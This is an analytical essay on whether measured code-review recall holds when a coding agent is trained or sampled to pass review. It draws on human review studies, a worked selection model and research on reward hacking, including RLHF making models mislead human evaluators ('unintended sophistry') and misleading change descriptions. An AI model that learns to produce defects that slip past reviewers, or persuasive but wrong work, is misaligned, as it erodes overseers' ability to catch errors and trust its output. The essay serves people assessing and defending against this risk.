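# Do code-review recall figures hold for agent code optimized to pass review?

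## What a code-review recall figure measures

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it enters the shared code base. The author submits a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. (On GitHub and similar platforms, a diff submitted for review is a pull request.) The reviewer comments on the diff and either approves it or sends it back. Teams do this partly to share knowledge and keep code readable, but they also expect reviewers to catch defects before users encounter them. Researchers have tried for decades to measure how often reviewers catch them.

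Suppose a team has measured that its reviewers catch 70% of bugs. The team then adopts a coding agent, a language model that writes and submits diffs on its own, and the agent's developer trained it partly on whether reviewers approved its work. Whether the team can expect its reviewers to catch 70% of the agent's bugs depends on how that training affected the bugs and where the 70% figure came from.

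### Recall, miss rate and training on approval

Recall is the share of defective diffs that reviewers flag. The miss rate is the share they approve, or one minus recall. If 100 diffs contain a bug and reviewers flag 70 of them, recall is 70% and the miss rate is 30%. Many machine-learning papers call the miss rate the "false positive rate" because they count approval as the positive verdict. Some studies count individual defects instead of diffs, which can change the figure a lot. A reviewer who finds one of three bugs in a diff has caught the defective diff but only a third of its defects.

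Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a reviewer who rejects everything has a recall of 100% and is useless. Calculating recall also requires a denominator, the total number of defective diffs (or defects) in the code under review. That number depends on the standard of correctness, called the ground truth, which is the source of most problems with published figures.

In reinforcement learning with an approval reward, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a task and writes one or more diffs. A checker, which can be a human reviewer, a second model acting as judge, or a test suite, approves or rejects each diff. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs like the approved ones more likely and outputs like the rejected ones less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times. A defective diff that the checker approves receives the same reward as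 a correct one. An oracle reward would go only to work that is correct by the ground truth, but nobody has a complete ground truth for most real software. A team can also optimize for approval without training, by generating ten diffs and submitting the one that a judge model scores highest.

### Where the defects come from

A bug that makes a billing function charge the wrong amount when a customer changes plan on 29 February can reach a reviewer in three ways.

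If a programmer forgets leap years, the resulting bug is accidental, and no process has selected it for being easy or hard to see.

The code may instead come from an agent trained on reviewer approval. Early in training, some of the agent's faulty date code crashed or contained an odd-looking branch, and reviewers rejected it. Other faulty versions silently fell back to a default date, and reviewers approved them. After enough rounds, the agent writes silent fallbacks. It can learn to do this without knowing that the code is wrong or having any model of the reviewer, because training only has to reinforce what passes. A diff from an agent trained this way is an optimized diff, a term that doesn't imply intent to deceive.

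In the third case, the author knows about the flaw and arranges the diff to hide it, for instance by placing the faulty line in a 600-line renaming. The author could be a human saboteur or a model pursuing its own aim.

Selection without intent can make bugs harder to find only if reviewers make systematic errors, meaning mistakes that recur on the same kind of code. If reviewers reliably overlook one kind of bug, selection can push the policy towards that kind and so lower recall. Random misses, such as those caused by a bad night's sleep, don't give the policy a pattern to learn, because they make no kind of bug more likely than another to pass review.

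The human studies below all cover accidental bugs, or flaws that researchers planted to resemble them. Several of their results are not recall figures, and the rest are at best baselines for recall on code that nobody had optimized to pass the review.

### An experiment with no denominator

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran a randomized experiment on a live commercial project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system, about 55,000 new lines of C++. The developers used inspections, an older and more formal kind of review in which each reviewer reads the code alone and the group then meets to collect what it found. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers (one, two or four), the number of separate sessions, and whether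 the code's author had to fix the first session's defects before the second. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Two reviewers found as many defects per thousand lines as four did, and one reviewer found fewer.

The experiment can rank ways of reviewing against one another, but it cannot give the share of defects that any of them caught. Porter and colleagues wrote that measuring that share directly was "impossible", since nobody knows how many defects a piece of code contains, and they looked at three substitutes. One is the number of defects found per thousand lines, which is always available, but using it means assuming that all code is equally buggy. Another is to follow the code through testing and into the field, which is more accurate, but the result isn't available until long after the project ends, and some defects may still be undiscovered.

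The remaining substitute was capture-recapture, a method better known for estimating animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 bugs, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about 40% of all the bugs. If 8 bugs are 40% of the total, the total is 20. Together the two found 14 different bugs, so their estimated joint recall is 70%. This simple version of the method assumes that every bug is equally easy to see. When some bugs are obvious and others nearly invisible, both reviewers find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap, so the method underestimates the total and overestimates recall. At Lucent the problem was too little overlap. Reviewers often found completely different defects, and in single-session inspections with two or four reviewers the median overlap was zero,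 so the method often couldn't produce an estimate.

Porter and colleagues also sorted the issues that reviewers raised at the meetings: 18% were true defects, 60% concerned readability and coding style, and 22% led to no change. A team that computes its recall from "diffs that reviewers sent back" would therefore count many style comments as detected defects.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can get a denominator for recall by planting bugs in the code. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) describe an early study in which researchers injected vulnerable code into a web application called Anchor CMS and hired thirty developers to review it. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, and no developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better reviewers. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their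 apparent skill may partly have been a greater willingness to report problems.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, planted two vulnerabilities in 160 lines of Java that handled user registration. The code wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a hashing algorithm that attackers have long known how to defeat. Both flaws are common, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both. The 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, then reviewed the code under four sets of instructions.

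| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code (no mention of security) | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Pooling the two flaws, reviewers with ordinary instructions made 8 of 66 possible catches, or 12%. Reviewers who heard that security mattered made 44 of 82, or 54%. The checklists brought no significant further gain. (Braz and colleagues describe the effect as an eightfold increase. That is a ratio of odds; the plain detection rate rose about four and a half times.)

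Each recall figure applies only to the instructions the reviewers were given. A team that measured 54% in a security exercise would greatly overestimate recall in everyday review, which looks more like the first row. The one person in the first group who spotted the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this flaw. Several of the others were focused on matters unrelated to security, such as structure and readability, and one assumed that somebody else would do a security assessment. Since 32 of 33 people missed the same flaw, and their reasons were so similar, the misses seem to reflect a systematic error rather than random lapses. An agent rewarded for approval could learn to exploit that kind of error.

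Planting flaws in code gives recall an exact denominator, but it includes only the flaws a researcher thought of. Braz and colleagues chose theirs partly because a standard checklist could reveal them, and they wrote a self-contained change, so reviewers didn't need to know what files elsewhere in the codebase did. The reviewers were volunteers, and of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 150 remained in the analysis.

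Newer controlled experiments have planted bugs in code but have not produced an updated recall figure. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files containing injected faults. Some passages were labelled as written by a language model, although humans had written all the original code. Participants spent more time looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% more for complex code, but scanned them about as thoroughly as the others. It is unknown whether the extra time helped them catch more bugs, because the researchers deliberately did not score detection and told participants so.

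*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), a controlled experiment with 29 developers and 72 reviews, measured which issues people found in code with planted problems. It reports that access to a ChatGPT-based review significantly raised only the number of low-severity issues that developers identified. A team whose reviewers rely on such a tool could therefore raise its overall recall without catching any more of the serious bugs.

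### Bugs that surface later

Instead of planting bugs, researchers can follow a large number of real changes after review and count those that later need fixing as misses. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Code Review Quality* for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, using changes that entered the code base during 2013. To trace bugs to their origins, they used SZZ, an algorithm that is common in this literature. SZZ takes the lines that a bug fix removed or altered, searches the version history for the earlier change that last touched them, and marks that change as the source of the bug.

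Of 28,127 approving reviews, 15,188 (54%) let through a change that SZZ later identified as introducing a bug. The 54% is a share of approvals, not of all the buggy changes reviewed, so it isn't a miss rate and doesn't imply a recall of 46%.

The 54% figure is the share of approved changes that were buggy, so it is neither a recall figure nor a miss rate. Both of those require a count of all defective changes, including the ones reviewers caught. If 540 of 1,000 approved changes prove buggy, the figure is 54% regardless of how many other buggy changes reviewers stopped. If they stopped 60, they caught 60 out of 600 and their recall was 10%. If they stopped 5,400, they caught 5,400 out of 5,940 and their recall was 91%.

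The 54% has errors in both directions. Mozilla's tracker does not separate bugs from feature requests, so Kononenko and colleagues treated every change as a bug fix, which inflates the count. They also checked a sample of SZZ's output by hand and found that 9% of the blamed changes involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. But their version of SZZ ignores lines that a fix adds, so it misses bugs that were fixed only by adding code, such as a missing check. Earlier studies of the same project, covering earlier periods, put the share of buggy changes at 30% and 42%.

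The study's comparisons between reviews are more useful to the team with the agent. Reviewers with longer queues of pending requests more often approved changes that proved buggy. An agent that submits diffs all day will lengthen everyone's queue, so the baseline might get worse even if the agent's bugs were no harder to see than a human's. Larger patches also proved buggy more often, but this is weaker evidence about reviewing than it seems, since a larger patch has more room for bugs. Each of the study's models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation.

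### Why 516 catches and 374 misses do not make 58%

The Mozilla count doesn't include security defects that reviewers caught. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, collected both catches and misses for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They found 516 reviews in which a reviewer identified a security defect and 374 in which one got through. Dividing 516 by the total of 890 gives an apparent recall of 58%.

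The problem is that Paul and colleagues collected the catches and the misses in different ways. For the catches, they searched the comments on 404,878 review requests for 105 security-related words, such as "overflow" and "password". The search returned 7,572 comments, which two of them narrowed by hand to 516 reviews. For the misses, they started with 591 fixed security defects from the project's bug tracker. They kept the 239 whose fixes had gone through the project's own review system, then used a version of SZZ and manual checks to trace these back to 374 contributing changes. Because one defect could be traced to several changes, the two totals also don't count the same thing.

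Neither set's size depends on the other's. A longer list of search words could have enlarged the first, and another year of bug reports could have enlarged the second. Either would have changed the "recall", even if everyone had reviewed code in exactly the same way.

Paul and colleagues do not claim this. They ran a case-control study, a design from medicine in which researchers pick one group of people with a disease and another without it, then compare their histories to find what differs. If a hospital study enrolls 500 lung cancer patients and 400 healthy people, that does not mean 56% of the population has lung cancer.

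Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws that are visible in a few lines of code, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated buffer size. They were more likely to miss flaws that only show when someone runs the code, or that require understanding a much larger part of the program, such as mistakes in how long a resource stays in use or how the system manages authentication. An agent optimized to pass review could in principle shift toward the kinds of flaws reviewers tend to miss. It is not clear that adjusting for reviewers' experience would help. In the Chromium OS data, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability, while at Mozilla the less experienced reviewers did worse.

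### Counting only what reviewers noticed

Some studies examine only review comments. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) started with 432,585 comments from four projects in the OpenStack and Qt communities. After a keyword search and manual reading, 614 were found to identify a security defect, or about one in 700. The comments alone are not enough to tell whether reviewers overlooked most security defects or the code had few of them.

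Researchers then use such collections as answer keys. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could find the defects that human reviewers had flagged in 534 code files from the same set. The result measures agreement with those reviewers, so a flaw that both the reviewers and the model missed isn't counted.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much human comments leave out. It compares 739 human comments on 240 pull requests with ChatGPT-4's suggestions on the same pull requests. The model found only 10% of the issues that humans had raised, but it made roughly 2.4 times as many suggestions, and about 40% of its additional suggestions pointed to meaningful quality problems. If each suggestion counts as one issue, the model found around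 90 real issues that the humans had not mentioned for every 100 that the humans raised. The human reviewers would therefore score a little over 50% against the combined list, compared with 100% against their own comments. This figure does not carry over to defects, because these are quality issues in a broad sense and many are presumably milder than a bug.

A 2006 industry study at Cisco used a different measure that doesn't require knowing how many defects the code contained. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers and defines a review's effectiveness as the number of defects found per thousand lines. The company that sold Cisco its review software also produced the analysis, so the findings should be read with some caution. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change with explanations for the reviewer,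 and those reviews found barely any defects. Authors may have caught their own bugs while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the notes described. The analysts read 300 of the annotated reviews and chose the first explanation, citing cases where reviewers argued with the notes. They may be right about those programmers. But the number of defects found per thousand lines falls both when code gets cleaner and when reviewers stop looking, and coding agents can attach a fluent explanation to every diff they submit.

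### One reviewer, two denominators

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of denominator can change a recall figure when the reviewer stays the same. Its reviewers are AI agents, so it doesn't measure human recall. The benchmark contains 1,000 review tasks built from open-source projects. Half use bugs that a human reviewer pointed out before the change was merged into the code base. The other half use bugs that people discovered only after the merge and that the SZZ algorithm, with further filtering, traced back to the change. An agent counts as catching the bug if one of its top five comments identifies it.

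The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had found before the merge and 64.2% of those that surfaced afterwards. A gap in this direction is expected, since any bug a reviewer has already spotted must be possible to spot by reading the diff. The agent's headline figure of 71.9% is the midpoint of the two because Yang and colleagues sampled 500 tasks of each kind. With four late-surfacing bugs for every early one, the same agent would score about 67%. On private industrial repositories, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project, results fell by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues also saw agents trust misleading descriptions of a change, which is the same concern raised by the Cisco annotations.

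The team's 70% figure likewise depends on how much of its bug list came from its own review comments and how much from its bug tracker. A list drawn mostly from review comments will overstate the recall of any new reviewer tested on it. Bugs from those comments can't be used to measure the original reviewers' recall, because those reviewers caught all of them.

### The bugs that nobody finds

Even a perfect merger of review comments and bug reports would omit the defects that no one ever discovers. Suppose that reviewers caught 70 bugs and users later ran into 30 more. Recall from the field data is 70 out of 100. If another 40 bugs sit in the code undetected, the true figure is 70 out of 140, or 50%. In general, field data give

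caught ÷ (caught + found later)

where true recall is

caught ÷ (caught + found later + never found).

Recall calculated from field data leaves out missed bugs that nobody has discovered, so it can't be lower than true recall if the counts are correct. The counts may be wrong, because a tracing algorithm that attributes bugs to the wrong changes adds false misses and lowers the figure. The undiscovered bugs are also unlikely to be a random sample of all bugs. A fault that crashes the program tends to get reported, but one that slightly corrupts a total in a case that comes up twice a year may never be found, and a reviewer would also struggle to see it in the diff. A 70% recall figure from field data is therefore probably too high even for accidental bugs written by the team's own programmers.

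## A worked example: how recall falls when approval is rewarded

Recall can fall even if reviewers stay as careful as they were when it was measured, because it also depends on the mix of defects they receive. Rewarding approval changes that mix. The following invented example uses round numbers to show the effect.

Suppose a team measures its reviewers' recall on defective diffs from a coding agent that has not yet been trained on approval. In 80% of these diffs, the defect is easy to spot because the code crashes on ordinary input or a branch looks odd on the page. Reviewers miss 10% of these. In the other 20%, the defect is hard to spot, as in the billing function that silently falls back to a default date, and reviewers miss 90% of them. Out of 100 defective diffs, they approve 8 easy ones and 18 hard ones, so the miss rate is 26% and recall is 74%.

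### What happens when the agent repeats what passed

Suppose the agent now learns in a very crude way, by reproducing only the diffs that reviewers approved, in the same proportions. Since 8 easy defects and 18 hard ones got through, 31% of the defective diffs in its next batch are easy and 69% are hard. The reviewers still miss 10% of the easy defects and 90% of the hard ones, so they now miss 65% overall, and recall falls from 74% to 35%.

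After a second round, 95% of the defective diffs are hard and recall is 14%. After a third, recall is just over 10%. It falls because a larger share of the defective diffs are hard, though no individual diff has become harder to review. Recall cannot fall below 10%, because reviewers still catch one in ten hard defects.

An agent that only repeats what passed may sound like a caricature, but it is close to what theory predicts for reinforcement learning. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, consider training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers often add to stop the model drifting too far. They prove that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy becomes the original model restricted to the outputs that the checker accepts. (Their proof assumes that the checker always gives the same output the same verdict. That assumption matters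 a good deal below.)

Real training usually doesn't go this far, because developers keep the penalty or mix in other data. Suppose that half of the defective diffs the agent learns from in each round are its original ones and half come from the latest approved batch. Recall then falls from 74% to 54% after one round and levels off at about 45%, a much smaller drop than without mixing.

### What decides the size of the fall

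The two kinds of defect were a convenience. In general, let each defective diff have its own probability m that reviewers approve it, and let M be the average of m over the agent's defective diffs, which is the miss rate. One round of selection multiplies each diff's share by m ÷ M. The new miss rate is therefore the average of m × m ÷ M, or

new miss rate = (average of m²) ÷ M

The variance V of m is the average of m² minus M², so the average of m² is V + M². Substituting gives

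new miss rate = M + V ÷ M

The miss rate m rises by its variance V divided by its mean. In the example, the average of m² is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, so V is 0.17 − 0.26² = 0.1024. Dividing V by the mean of 0.26 gives a rise of 39 percentage points, from 26% to 65%.

If all defects are equally hard to see, reviewers miss each defective diff with the same 26% probability, so V is zero and recall stays at 74% through any number of rounds. If instead a reviewer's verdict on each diff is fixed, so that 26% of the defective diffs always pass and the rest never do, V ÷ M is 0.74, the miss rate rises to 100%, and recall falls to zero after a single round. A baseline recall of 74% is consistent with both cases and with everything in between. Unlike random errors, systematic errors recur on the same diff, and only they contribute to V.

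Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their main example is image generators whose users pick a favourite from several pictures and whose developers retrain the model on the favourites. When users choose from very many pictures, each retraining multiplies a picture's share by its score divided by the average score. The worked example here uses the same rule, with approval probability in place of the score. The expected score rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the score's variance, and it stops rising only when all the remaining outputs score the same. Over many rounds, the model converges on the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start. Among the agent's defective diffs, these are the hard ones, which is why recall has a floor of 10%.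 They also show that when developers add original data every round, the model stays within a bounded distance of where it began, while the expected score still ends up higher.

A team could estimate V without training anything. The average of m² is the probability that two reviewers with the same habits, working separately, both approve the same defective diff. Dividing it by M gives the probability that the second reviewer approves a defective diff that the first approved. So if the second reviewer misses 65% of what the first missed, one round of selection would take the miss rate to 65%. Few of the human studies report the data needed for this calculation, but almost every reviewer with ordinary instructions missed the logged password, which suggests that V can be large.

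Better data exist for model judges. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more judges, but a third were. These are mathematics answers, not diffs, but the misses clearly concentrate on particular answers, as they must for selection to lower recall.

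### When the baseline is an upper bound

Training doesn't have to follow approval exactly for the baseline to fail in the same direction. Suppose it multiplies the share of each defective diff by some weight w, whatever the reason. Then

new miss rate = M + (covariance of m and w) ÷ (average of w)

The covariance is positive if training tends to favour the defects that reviewers miss more often, and negative if it tends to favour the ones they catch. When w equals m, the covariance is the variance of m, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

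The baseline recall is therefore an upper bound if the same reviewers work under the same conditions and training never favours an easier-to-catch defect over a harder one. The condition on training is stricter than necessary, because the bound still holds after some shift towards easier defects, as long as the covariance doesn't turn negative. But it is simpler to reason about, and an approval reward from the same reviewers meets it automatically, because the defects they miss more often also earn the reward more often.

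Most agents are trained against a model judge, a test suite or the ratings of paid contractors, not on the approval of the people who will later review their work. In that case, w depends on what the training checker misses, while m depends on what the team misses. The bound still holds if whatever gets past the training checker also tends to get past the team. That is plausible for tidy-looking code with a wrong default, but nobody can tell from the team's own recall figure whether it's true.

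The formulas start from recall on the agent's own defects before optimization, but nearly all the published human figures come from programmers' accidental bugs. Using one of those figures as an upper bound also assumes that the agent's defects were at least as hard to see as the programmers' before optimization began. The baseline may also be measured wrongly. Undiscovered bugs make it too high, which leaves the bound true but loose. False misses from a tracing algorithm make it too low, and if they outweigh the undiscovered bugs, true recall could exceed the bound.

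### How the bound fails

Suppose training changes the mix to 95% easy defects and 5% hard ones. Reviewers now miss 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14% of defects, so recall rises from 74% to 86%.

A test suite in the reward could produce this mix. In the Chromium OS data, reviewers tended to miss flaws that only show when someone runs the code, as test suites do. The suite would need to weed out about four in five of the hard defects and none of the easy ones. One round of selection on approval would then lower recall from 86% to 64%. When a reward combines tests with approval, the tests raise recall by removing defects that reviewers would miss, while selection on approval lowers it. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the tests cover the kinds of flaws reviewers miss.

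Defects from outside the original population can move recall either way. The floor of 10% assumes that training only changes the proportions of diffs the agent could already write. But training a large language model on one task also changes its output on others, and diffs that were once too rare for anyone to have seen can become common. Recall would drop to about 1% if most defects were of a new kind that reviewers miss 99% of the time. If the new defects were instead calls to functions that don't exist, reviewers might catch nearly all of them, and recall would rise well above 74%.

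Recall also changes when reviewers do. Suppose that after the first round the team notices all the silent fallbacks, and its reviewers start looking for them and miss only 30% of the hard defects. Recall is then 76%, slightly better than the baseline, even though selection has had its full effect and 69% of the defects are now hard. A warning can plausibly help that much, judging by the gain from security instructions in the experiment with the planted password flaws. Recall can also fall without any training. If a longer queue makes reviewers miss 30% of easy defects instead of 10%, recall on the original mix falls to 58%.

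### Falling recall, cleaner code

The calculation so far has left out the agent's correct diffs, which affect the result. If half of the agent's diffs are correct and reviewers approve 90% of those, then out of 100 diffs they approve 45 correct ones, 4 with easy defects and 9 with hard defects. So 13 of the 58 approved diffs, or 22%, are defective. The agent again reproduces only what passed.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
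|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74% | 35% | 14% | 10% |
| Defective share of submitted diffs | 50% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Share of submitted diffs that reviewers approve | 58% | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| Defective share of approved diffs | 22% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Defective diffs approved per 100 submitted | 13.0 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

After one round, recall has halved, but the share of approved diffs that are defective has also fallen, from 22% to 17%. Correct diffs are approved so much more often than diffs with easy defects that rewarding approval replaces almost all the easy defects with correct work. Recall doesn't reflect this improvement because it is calculated only from defective diffs.

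A team that wants to know its risk needs the defective share d of the submitted diffs, the miss rate M, and the rate a at which reviewers approve correct work:

defective share of approved diffs = d × M ÷ (d × M + (1 − d) × a)

If one in 10,000 of an agent's diffs is defective and reviewers have a recall of zero, about 0.01% of the approved diffs are defective. If half of the agent's diffs are defective, 10% of the approved diffs are defective, even if reviewers catch nine in ten defective diffs and approve nine in ten correct ones.

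The last row of the table shows that the number of defective diffs approved per 100 submitted rises from 13 to 15, because reviewers now approve nearly everything. A team that needs a fixed number of finished changes still ends up with fewer defects, but a team that lets the agent submit as much as it likes may end up with more. After one round, nearly all the defective diffs that get through are hard, compared with 9 of 13 at the start. If the features that hide a defect from reviewers also hide it from users, the team will learn about fewer defects, and later than before.

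Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a general account of when the defective share falls. They model reinforcement learning with a noisy pass/fail checker as a form of natural selection, in which outputs with above-average rewards spread. Whether the defective share falls depends on the checker's approval rate for correct outputs minus its approval rate for wrong ones. If the difference is positive, wrong outputs die out and noise only slows this down, but if it is negative, they take over. When they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, the reversal came at a difference of zero, as they expected. Consistent with this, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that real test suites that were weak but still informative did not amplify wrong-but-passing programs in any of three model families.

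In the worked example, the difference between the approval rates of correct and defective diffs starts at 0.64. It shrinks to 0.25 after one round and 0.04 after two, because the defects that remain are the ones that pass review. Reviewers approve hard defects exactly as often as correct diffs, so the defective share stops falling at 17% once the easy defects are gone. The model in *Rate or Fate?* has no such floor because it gives all wrong outputs the same chance of passing.

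The improvement would reverse if reviewers approved slightly more of the hard defects, 95%, and still approved 90% of correct diffs. The defective share of the agent's output would fall from 50% to 19% over two rounds and then start to climb. By the thirtieth round, more than half of the output would be defective again, and almost all of those defects would be hard to see. A developer who watched only the first few rounds would conclude, correctly for those rounds, that approval training was making the agent more reliable.

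Recall and the defective share of approved code diverge in the same way on test suites, even without any training against the suite. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used short Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with its original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar reanalysed these data and found that the miss rate was lower for weaker models. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

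The same tests caught 98.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 69% of the strong model's. Across 17 models, the miss rate rose almost in step with ability. GPT-4o's approved programs were still more likely to be correct, because it wrote far fewer wrong programs. Iyengar concludes that a checker needs to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

### How little pressure it takes

Selection can happen without a long training run. Suppose a checker misses 20% of defective diffs, and an agent that cannot solve a task writes ten wrong candidates. If the candidates pass or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one passes about 89% of the time.

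Assuming the tries are independent makes this figure too high for most real tasks. Iyengar reports a similar effect for correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the real figure is 61% because the model almost never solves some of them. Wrong candidates that pass are probably concentrated on certain tasks too. If every wrong candidate passed on a fifth of the tasks and none passed on the rest, submitting ten wrong candidates for a task would be no more likely to get one through than submitting a single one.

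Another way to measure the pressure is by how far the policy has to move, usually expressed as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and it is measured in nats. If every output the new policy produces is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as before, the policy has moved by one nat.

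Now suppose the reviewer always gives the same verdict on a given diff and has a recall of 80%. To bring recall to zero, the agent has to drop the 80% of its defective diffs that fail and make each of the others five times as likely, which is a shift of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* gives the general rule that keeping only the samples in an accepted set produces a shift equal to the negative logarithm of that set's original probability. The shift is smaller when measured over all of the agent's output. If half the diffs are correct and 90% of those pass, the accepted set has a probability of 55%, and the shift is about 0.6 nats.

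For comparison, OpenAI reports that in its early work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically moved a model by around 10 nats before the true objective began to suffer. Picking the best of *n* samples would need an *n* of about 60,000 to move it as far. The comparison is loose because much of the movement in a training run, such as changes in style, is unrelated to passing review. But a small divergence is not evidence that recall hasn't fallen.

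The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-*n* sampling, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, can also mislead here because it is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their simplest example, half of the outputs pass, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 regardless of the number of samples. By the same reasoning, the limit is ln 5 when a fifth pass. In that case, with ten samples, the formula gives 1.4 nats, but the true divergence is 1.1.

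Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study the effect of limiting how far the policy may move. Sampling until the checker accepts an output takes 1/(acceptance rate) draws on average, or five draws at a 20% acceptance rate. At that rate, it also makes each accepted output five times as likely, which a strict enough limit would prevent. Such a limit would protect recall, but it would equally restrict the shift towards correct work.

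### Sampling until something passes

Much of the published theory concerns agents that generate many candidates and submit one that a checker accepts, with no training. The accuracy of this method cannot exceed the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which in the worked example is 45 out of 58, or 78%. Iyengar's formula for a single generator multiplies that share by the chance that at least one candidate passes. The agent delivers a correct diff 45% of the time with one candidate per task, 72% with three, and never more than 78% however many it generates.

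*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports an early case of this gap. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of MATH problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a reward model picked the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

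More attempts can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that are wrong grows with the number of attempts. The agent solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a wrong program is more likely to be the first to pass. If the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even with free computation.

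A team also cannot predict the result of heavy sampling from light sampling. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the checker, any accuracy observed with few samples is compatible with any accuracy, from zero to perfect, with many. The result of light sampling depends mostly on how the checker scores typical outputs, while the result of heavy sampling depends mostly on the few outputs it scores highest. A baseline recall figure has the same weakness because it averages over typical defects.

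Adding reviewers helps only if their errors differ. Iyengar compared one model judge with a majority vote of nine. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and final accuracy rose by up to 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, most of the judges accepted the same wrong answers so often that the vote accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single judge, and accuracy barely changed.

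## Student reviewers judging programs before and after reinforcement learning

Testing the selection calculation on people requires programs from one model before and after training, reviewers who don't know which are which, and an independent way to tell which programs are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their reviewers caught about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 52% of those it wrote afterward.

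In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. They call this effect unintended sophistry because no developer asks for it.

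### Ten students with ten minutes per program

The model trained with reinforcement learning was Deepseek-Coder-7B, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters. Its tasks came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Some wrong programs may pass all their tests, but a program that fails one is almost certainly wrong, so the list of defective programs is more trustworthy here than in most of the human studies above.

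Wen and colleagues made the starting model by training a model to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then ran reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems to get the trained model.

The researchers hired 20 people experienced in Python, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, to judge the programs. After a trial of ten programs each, the researchers dropped those who were very careless and those who cheated, for instance by handing in answers that read like ChatGPT's, which left ten reviewers. These reviewers judged programs from both models for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own test inputs and run the code. They didn't know which model had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

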